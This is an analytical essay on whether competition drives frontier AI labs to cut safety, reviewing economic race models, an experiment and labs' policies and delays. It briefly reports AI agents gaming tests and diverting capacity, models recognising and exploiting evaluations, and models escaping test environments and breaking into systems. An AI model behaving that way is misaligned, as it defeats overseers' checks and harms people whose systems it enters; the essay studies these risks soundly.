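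Gan fixes safety research at 5%, which removes the choice that matters most for safety spending. Gan does this because income from customers doesn't count towards a lab's payoff in the model, so a lab free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety without lowering its payoff. Real labs need that income to pay for their computers. When Gan instead makes every lab put 25% into safety, the labs raise research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. The other two models let firms choose their level of safety, but firms in those models don't fund their research by serving customers along the way.

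The effect of adding labs depends on how Gan counts danger. In the main case, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous at a given pace whether it has two labs or ten. In the alternative, each lab adds its own danger. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth lab would make each of the others race slightly less hard, because the prize becomes a smaller share of the labs' combined potential earnings. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because the fourth lab's model could also go wrong.

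Each lab in Gan's model also has its own computers, which disappear if the lab drops out. In practice, a lab that drops out may pass its computers on, much as xAI now rents out capacity at Colossus 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to this by holding the industry's resources fixed. The fall from 75% to 53% in Gan's model when three labs become two may therefore be too optimistic.

All three models also assume that the race ends. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development might instead go on indefinitely, with firms competing to stay ahead and no final prize. They add that latecomers can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and sometimes do better. If so, speed is worth less and labs have less reason to neglect safety. Competition in chipmaking has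 had no end point, and TSMC is now letting rivals adopt the newest lithography machines first. An AI that greatly speeds up AI research would bring the AI industry closer to a race with an end.

In an endless race, a firm far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, according to Askell and colleagues, and the formula Δ/e from Armstrong and colleagues implies the same. Intel's behavior doesn't fit this pattern well. It was well ahead in manufacturing when a researcher described the danger of speculative execution in the mid-2000s, and it carried on as before. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster wipes out everything the winner has gained, whereas Intel could expect to survive a security flaw, so it had less reason to use its lead to be careful.

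### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how pairs of players behave in a simplified race. In each round a player could choose Safe, which moved the player one step, or Unsafe, which moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

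The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choices either. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen it.

Players also seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more risk-taking. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

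The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the results are weak evidence about harm that falls on everyone. They still suggest that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when the size of the risk hardly affects them. The labs in Gan's model cannot copy each other, because each one picks a research share at the start and keeps to it. Real labs see each other's releases every few weeks and can change their plans in response.

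## When a lab has its own reasons to spend on safety

In the race models, safety is something a lab gives up to win, but real labs can also have selfish reasons to be careful. Customers may pay more for a safer model, and a disaster could wipe out a lab's profits along with everyone else's. A lab that is ahead may also be able to slow down without losing much.

### Customers who pay for a safer model

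Many of a lab's customers are businesses that build its model into their own services. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency takes the blame, so it has a reason to pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one lab that sells to several competing firms:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its model.
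2. Each firm bargains with the lab over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for consumers.

A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β. N is the total safety training behind the firm's model, including both the lab's and the firm's own. The term b is the cost of the accidents that training can prevent, β is how quickly training prevents them, and a covers everything else. The lab pays nothing when an accident happens, and it gains from safety only because it can bargain for a share of the money a safer model saves the firms.

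Competition affects safety in two ways. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so safety is worth more to the firm than to the industry as a whole. But as the number of firms grows, each one sells less and has less to protect. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms that do some of their own training. It assumes that their products are partly interchangeable (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the training halves the preventable accidents. Training is indexed so that each firm does 100 when there are two firms.

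| Competing firms | Training behind each firm's model | Training that would maximise the firms' and lab's combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten firms, each one pays for twice as much safety as is best for the industry, but a third less than it would if it had only one competitor. But the lab's own safety training serves every customer at once, so it becomes more worthwhile as the number of customers grows. With enough customers, the lab does so much safety training that the firms stop adding any safety of their own.

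The lab can still do too little training, because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat fee, captures half of what its customer firms save, and has to quadruple its training to double their benefit. It then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the firms add training of their own, they make up the difference, so safety costs more but doesn't fall. Fees per token weaken the lab's incentive further, because they raise the firm's cost for each extra sale, which reduces what the lab can recover. By this reasoning, Anthropic's fixed rates for reserved capacity give it a stronger incentive to train than its token prices do.

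Making the lab legally liable for accidents might do little for safety. Tsoy finds that if a law moved some of the firms' existing costs to the lab, the fee would rise to match and safety would stay the same. Liability for harm that nobody currently pays for does increase safety training, provided that training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, liability mainly makes the business less profitable and reduces the incentive to invest.

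In Tsoy's model, competition between labs lowers the fee but doesn't change the amount of safety training, as long as customers find it hard to switch. If switching were free, labs would cut prices until they earned nothing and left the market. The condition on switching matters because moving between AI models is easy, though the shortage of processors probably limits it for now. A firm that chooses an open-weight model has to do any further safety training itself, and the model may end up with less safety training in total.

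Tsoy gives no data on what customers pay for safety, and assumes that they know how safe a model is before they bargain. The chip record suggests this assumption matters a great deal. Buyers forced Intel to replace the Pentium once anyone could demonstrate its flaw, but would not pay for protection against Spectre that they couldn't assess. A business can count its chatbot's wrong answers, so a lab has good reason to reduce them. But the business can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks.

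### The danger that prices leave out

Even firms that understand a shared danger can spend too little on avoiding it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, modelled firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may divert some of that capacity to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without doing the work the test should check. The agent's objective is the sum of the firm's expected profit and a score for the unauthorised task.

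Market prices discourage AI agents from diverting capacity, up to a point. Diversion leaves firms with less useful AI, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because each agent's objective includes profit, the agents have more reason to do useful work.

Pinter then supposes that total diversion raises the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's income. The loss would not reduce the agents' scores on the unauthorised task, so they divert more as it becomes more likely and expected profit falls. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle with either 3% or 87% of capacity diverted, depending on what everyone expects.

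Firms choosing how much AI capacity to install take into account their own agents' diversion and their exposure to the common loss. But each firm treats the probability of that loss as fixed, because its own choice hardly changes it. In Pinter's one-industry example, the firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people as a whole. With two industries, more AI in one can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the other industry's agents back to useful work. In one such example, the market instead builds too little capacity in one of the industries.

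In an extension of the model, owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make cheating less rewarding. They don't necessarily buy too few, because when every firm checks more, useful production and wages both rise, and each firm gains less than it expected. Pinter has a clearer result on how firms divide their money between capacity and checks. Starting from the division firms would choose themselves, moving a little spending from capacity to checks barely changes useful output but reduces diversion and the risk to everyone.

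To guess at realistic sizes, Pinter asked four AI models for twelve assessments in all. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert 1–7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be 0.1–1.3% a year. Two of the 36 more specific scenarios they supplied implied chances of about 68% and 83%. These are AI systems' opinions, so they mainly show that the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured.

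Pinter's firms use AI rather than develop it, but each lab in Gan's model likewise counts only part of the danger its research adds.

### When a disaster would end both firms' profits

The blind spot shrinks when there are only two firms and each can see that its own choices affect the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such firms would hold back without government rules. They assume that the firms care only about profit and that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

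- Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing.
- While both firms are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike, with a hazard λ that may grow with the distance above the threshold.
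- A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival does.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, but the risk of losing everything lowers the effective growth rate by λ. If both stay exactly at the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk. Racing together is therefore worth more only when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

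Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows to the threshold removes the danger while it stays ahead, because only the more capable firm can cause a disaster. It gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is more than before because its rival no longer slows too. Slowing is still worthwhile if λ is above (1 − g)α.

With invented values of 40% a year for α, 20% for β and one half for g, the two cutoffs are 10% and 20% a year. The table shows what each firm's future is worth, in years of its current profit, if firms discount the future at 25% a year.

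| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both keep to the threshold | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or restraint |
| 25% a year | 3.3 | 6.7 | Restraint only |

At a 15% hazard, both firms would be better off holding back, but whether they do depends on what each expects of the other. If a firm expects its rival to race regardless, holding back would mean giving up 20% growth to avoid a 15% hazard, so it races too. If each firm expects the other to stop at the threshold, but to race forever once either crosses it, both can hold back.

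In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, firms can race even when all of them expect to lose. Each firm chooses only once, so one that holds back can't influence the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival sees the restraint and can match it.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If the threshold rises at 0.8 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall to 4% and 8%, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Restraint is also easier when more of a firm's gains come from its rival's losses (a higher β), since two firms that mostly take customers from each other lose little by slowing down together.

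The cutoffs are higher when racing makes profits grow faster. If racing together doubled both firms' profits each year and safety advanced half as fast, holding back together would be more profitable only if the chance of disaster exceeded about 29% a year. Anthropic's revenue has recently been growing faster than that, though its own research speed presumably explains only part of the growth. The formula also assumes that such growth would last forever, which overstates what a lab would lose by slowing down. Even so, a fast-growing lab would have to believe the danger was very large to slow down for profit alone.

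The firms in this model don't pay for safety research, and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. Their only precaution is delay. They count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider damage would find restraint easier.

### Models that rivals cannot see

A firm can match its rival's restraint only if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know the model exists. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

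With the same invented numbers, restraint fails even without a lag if the hazard is below 10%. It can hold with a lag of up to about eight months at a hazard of 11%, and up to about four years at 15%. From 20% upwards it can hold with any lag, because a firm would lose by racing even if nobody found out. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

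Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, so its rivals learned less than METR did. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. A lab could have an accident while using an unreleased model for its own research, which would make secrecy more dangerous than these figures suggest.

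### Why a leader might wait for its rival

In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained outcome, a firm that is behind always races, which does no harm until it catches up. Meanwhile, the leader may keep to the threshold and give up its lead because it expects the rival to hold back too once it has caught up.

How much this costs depends on the size of the lead. With the same numbers and a hazard of 15%, a leader that slows to the threshold earns a steady profit while the follower catches up, because the effects of its own progress and its rival's on that profit cancel out. Once the follower has caught up, both firms' profits grow by 10% a year.

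| Lead, in years of racing | Years until the follower catches up | Value of slowing down | Value of racing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

A leader six months ahead gains from waiting, but one three years ahead does better to keep racing, because a bigger lead takes longer to run down and so delays the benefit of joint restraint. Above 20%, the leader slows down however far ahead it is.

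In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bigger lead makes a firm more careful, because the race has a finish line and a firm far ahead can be careful and still cross it first. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no end, and extending the lead always adds to profit. Askell and colleagues expected a clear leader to be more cautious even in an endless race, which would be right if extending the lead eventually added little to its profit.

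Firms that have already passed the threshold have to pause completely and wait for safety to catch up, and the models they have already deployed remain dangerous in the meantime. In the example, two evenly matched firms facing a 15% hazard would pause only if they were within about eight months of racing from the threshold. Self-interested restraint therefore has to start early, before anyone can be sure how great the danger is.

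### What pairs of players did

Fernández Domingos and Han's experimental race gives some idea of how people choose between holding back and matching a rival. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who had advanced furthest at the end also won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything, and Unsafe choices made a setback more likely.

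| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At 90%, pairs who stayed safe had an expected payoff more than eight times that of pairs who never did, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, took significantly more risks, so players did not ignore the danger entirely.

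The payoffs help to explain why a 90% risk deterred players no more than a 60% risk did. Suppose each player must choose either Safe every time or Unsafe every time. At 90%, a player facing a safe rival expects 59 units from staying safe and 12 from taking risks. Against a risky rival, the player expects 5.4 units from staying safe and 6.8 from taking risks. Each player therefore does best by matching its rival, and the same holds at 60%. This resembles the middle band in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's expectations of its rival matter more than the exact size of the danger.

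The players' tendency to copy a rival's Unsafe choice looks weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. In that analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were only about 1.3 times as high after the rival had made one, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is even weaker. In the simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, which is unsurprising because Unsafe choices put players ahead. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to gamble, since only a winner could suffer a setback. A lab that caused a disaster while trying to catch up would face consequences even if it never took the lead.

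### One clear leader or close rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a clear leader can remove the danger by itself, and will do so if the hazard is high enough. It may also have more reason to invest in safety for its customers, since a lab in Tsoy's model trains more when it can bargain for a larger share of what its customers save. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same safety threshold, so a follower can race harmlessly until it reaches the frontier. But a lab desperate to catch up may skimp on safeguards, and then its AI model can be dangerous at a lower level of capability, which the leader's restraint does nothing to prevent. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, whose safeguards proved easy to get past, may be an example.

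Two close rivals are in a different position, because neither can remove the danger alone. If one slows down, the other soon takes the lead. But each has only a small lead to give up and would quickly find out whether the other will stop too. Both can therefore hold back without losing much, but whether they do depends on what each believes about the other. If the experiment is any guide, one risky release could be enough to make both race.

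Frontier AI currently looks more like the close race, with OpenAI and Anthropic earning similar amounts and open-weight models only months behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, but several other labs could reach the frontier soon after the leaders stopped. If the two biggest labs paused, the frontier would stay below the threshold only until the next lab caught up, unless that lab paused too.

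## What frontier labs have spent and promised

The race models represent a lab's caution as a single number, such as a safety level or a share of computing power. Real labs don't publish such a number, so the main evidence on whether competition is making them less careful comes from their policy announcements, staff moves and occasional model delays.

### Why safety spending is hard to measure

No accounting standard defines safety spending, so each lab decides what to count. Some of the work also pays for itself, such as training a model to follow instructions or guarding its weights from competitors. A lab can report a higher figure by labelling this work as safety, while critics can reach a lower one by counting only research that no customer would pay for.

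Spending is also a poor guide to results, since a lab can spend heavily on tests that miss the danger. Some outside groups grade the labs instead. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 index, and gave both a D+ for existential safety. The index covers policies, governance and disclosure, so the grades don't measure how much money or computing power a lab has put behind its policies.

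Four measures come closer: how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get, how long a lab tests a model before release, and how much time or revenue it gives up by waiting.

### Staff

The best recent staffing figure comes from *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), which reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment (making models follow human intentions and values), security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train its models or run them for customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

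People who can build frontier models are scarce, so a transfer like this probably costs Anthropic more than hiring the same number of new safety researchers would. But the transfer alone isn't enough to work out what share of Anthropic's staff work on safety.

However, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's group working on the long-term safety of AGI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and OpenAI may have put other people on related work.

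### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Labs seldom disclose what share of their computing power goes to safety. The best-known figure is a promise from July 2023, when OpenAI said it would give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and gave its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported a few days later, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

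Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied to the computing power the company had in July 2023. If its computing power grew threefold a year, like its computing bill, the promised amount would have equalled less than 1% of the total by July 2026. Outsiders could not check the allocation, so OpenAI faced few consequences for missing it until members of the team left and talked.

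Gan's race model allocates 5% of computing power to safety. In the first half of 2026, 5% of Anthropic's spending on research computing would have been about $325 million, and 20% would have been $1.3 billion.

### Testing time before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after about six months of safety work and testing. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, and that some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

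OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

The two periods aren't quite comparable. GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything then on sale. OpenAI's recent models have come out about seven weeks apart, each a smaller step, and testers can reuse what they learned from the previous one. But the pace of releases is partly a result of competition, so competition could still be partly to blame.

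A day of testing also reveals less than it used to. The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Short tests can still change a release. The same report describes several companies adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

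### Clauses that depend on rivals

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe the precautions a lab will take as its models become more dangerous, and most of the commitments are voluntary. The frameworks of three leading labs have allowed the lab to depart from its commitments if a competitor is less careful.

| Framework | What a rival would have to do | What the lab could then do |
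|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of the measures it recommends to the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming the change in risk, announcing the adjustment and judging that overall risk won't rise much |

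The argument for these clauses is that one lab's safeguards achieve little once another lab has gone without them. That works well for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little when a second lab removes its safeguards. The argument is weak for accidents, because each lab's model is a separate source of danger. If two labs each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%, so the second lab adds nine percentage points, nearly as much as the ten it would add alone.

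A clause like this can also weaken restraint before anyone uses it. A lab that knows its rivals will loosen their safeguards after a careless release has less to gain by staying strict, because it expects the strict standard to collapse anyway. But a lab considering a careless release also knows that it won't keep the advantage for long.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, went further than most. According to Futurism, its core promise was to stop training, and to refuse to deploy a system, if the company could not guarantee safeguards that met its own standards. The policy allowed exceptions for an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version widened them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise.

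The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the reason as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

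The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects, assess its models' alignment and publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends that every lab go further and make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal the model's weights, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally and unconditionally.

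Anthropic has instead made what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site summarising TIME's report, Anthropic also promises in the policy to match or surpass rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

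If three labs with a policy like this were level, each could reasonably conclude that it wasn't leading, and the two conditions on delay would not require any of them to slow down, however great the danger. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is leading, and outsiders would find that judgment hard to check while labs keep their best models private.

### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has sometimes accepted delay when no rule required it. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying it wanted more safety testing and did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the early market, and Claude went on sale in March 2023. By 2026 the two companies were earning similar amounts, so the delay may have cost Anthropic a lot for a few years but did not decide the competition between them.

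On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced further delays, including that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. The company could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

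Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous uses. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. The company had earlier limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested and strengthened its controls. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

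Amodei calls the six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But other research continues during the pause, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

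The forecasters expect the waiting period to matter more, if a lab keeps to it throughout the takeoff and applies it to every improvement in its models.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

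These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, from a model the forecasters built themselves. But the difference between the two kinds of delay makes sense. A lab that postpones one training run can use the time to improve its methods before the run starts. A waiting period keeps the strongest model out of the research that would build its successor, and the delay recurs with every new model.

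The release pause probably costs Anthropic the most money, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks, so each 1% of sales lost to a rival over six weeks would cost about $78 million. The actual loss depends on how many customers leave for a better model and how many come back.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, which suggests investors did not expect the delays to be expensive. But rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which may also have affected the price.

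A commenter under StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was a sacrifice, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been due to use its computing power for later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

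### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement that calls the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

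The center added its own charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is true, since the company announced the change itself. The first fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. None of the three shows how much the company spends on safety, and all three could be true of the most careful lab in the industry.

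In an essay published 12 days after the statement, Amodei sets out the company's position. He argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he accepts that the industry should slow down. His strategy, the "Race to the Top", is to make careful practices attractive enough for rivals to copy. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

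Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback, because it works better from the front and a lab at the front speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because rivals copy the racing as well as the precautions, and the precautions Anthropic sets as a standard are still far too weak. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, described colleagues as understanding the danger but being "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). Coxon did not believe that the company was cutting corners at that time but, eWeek reports, feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company to take larger risks.

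### How the record compares with the models

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had a clear lead, and just days testing o3, when it had close rivals. This pattern fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

Anthropic's change of policy fits Gan's model even better. Labs in the model accept delays under a common rule that they would refuse on their own, and Anthropic has said, in effect, that it would accept under a rule for everyone what it will not promise alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a single fortnight in June 2026 the two labs each called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. A lab that wanted a common rule and didn't have one would behave in the same way, so this need not be hypocritical.

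The November delays are harder to explain with the race models, unless they did the company little harm. With Gan's contest sensitivity, arriving six weeks later would cut a lab's odds against a rival by about 10%. Arriving two or three days later would cut them by less than 1%, which a company might well accept in return for better security and a better reputation. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the training delay is compatible with a hard race. The pause on releases is stronger evidence against one, because the company gave up sales.

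Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for more restraint. In it, each firm holds back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do come close to a written version of that strategy. Johnson reports that Amodei meant the pause to encourage other companies to call for a larger one. Anthropic has now given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models, which should make its restraint easier for rivals to verify, but only to the extent that the evaluators can report it.

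Tsoy's model, in which customers pay for a safer product, explains less of this. A business that uses Claude gains little when Anthropic stops strangers from misusing it. Recruits may take the place of customers in the model, since labs compete for them and they can choose an employer for its precautions. The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, and the effect can apply only to precautions that recruits know about.

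Money may matter too, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies for a market with few firms. Anthropic announced its delays 11 days after raising $81 billion. But OpenAI was also well funded when it denied its Superalignment team computing power.

### Why competition is hard to separate from other causes

Too many things changed in 2026 to tell why Anthropic delayed its next model. Johnson notes that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their testing environments, and that some broke into real systems. Voters turned against AI in the November midterm elections, and House Democrats had promised to regulate it. New York City's comptroller had urged Anthropic to postpone its share sale until it resolved concerns about safety and pace, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. People had also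 begun to sue AI companies for losing control of their systems. Any of these could have caused the delay, as could a real belief that the model was dangerous.

The same problem affects the evidence for a decline. OpenAI tested its models faster in the years when its rivals caught up, but in those years it also automated more of its tests and released models more often. Competition and capability have risen together, so labs have usually become more worried about their models and their rivals at the same time.

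Anthropic's governance is another possible cause of its delays. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Managers with that protection can give up profit more easily than most. If governance did cause the delays, they are weak evidence about what an ordinary company would do in the same race.

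Labs also choose which delays to announce. A lab that considers postponing a model and decides against it has no reason to tell anyone, so the public record includes delays that happened but almost none that competition prevented.

### What labs would have to disclose

Dates would be the most useful thing for labs to disclose, and among the easiest. For each model, a lab could publish when training ended, when its staff began to use the model, when safety tests started and finished, and when the model went on sale. With these dates for a few dozen releases from several labs, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival releases something better. If incidents were the main influence on testing time, it would get longer after an escape or a break-in, whatever rivals were doing.

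Labs could also report the share of research computing that goes to safety, using the same definition every year. Counting work that protects outsiders separately from work that mainly protects customers or the lab's own property would show how much of that computing goes to preventing shared harm. Without separate counts, a lab could raise its total by using more computing to guard its weights from competitors.

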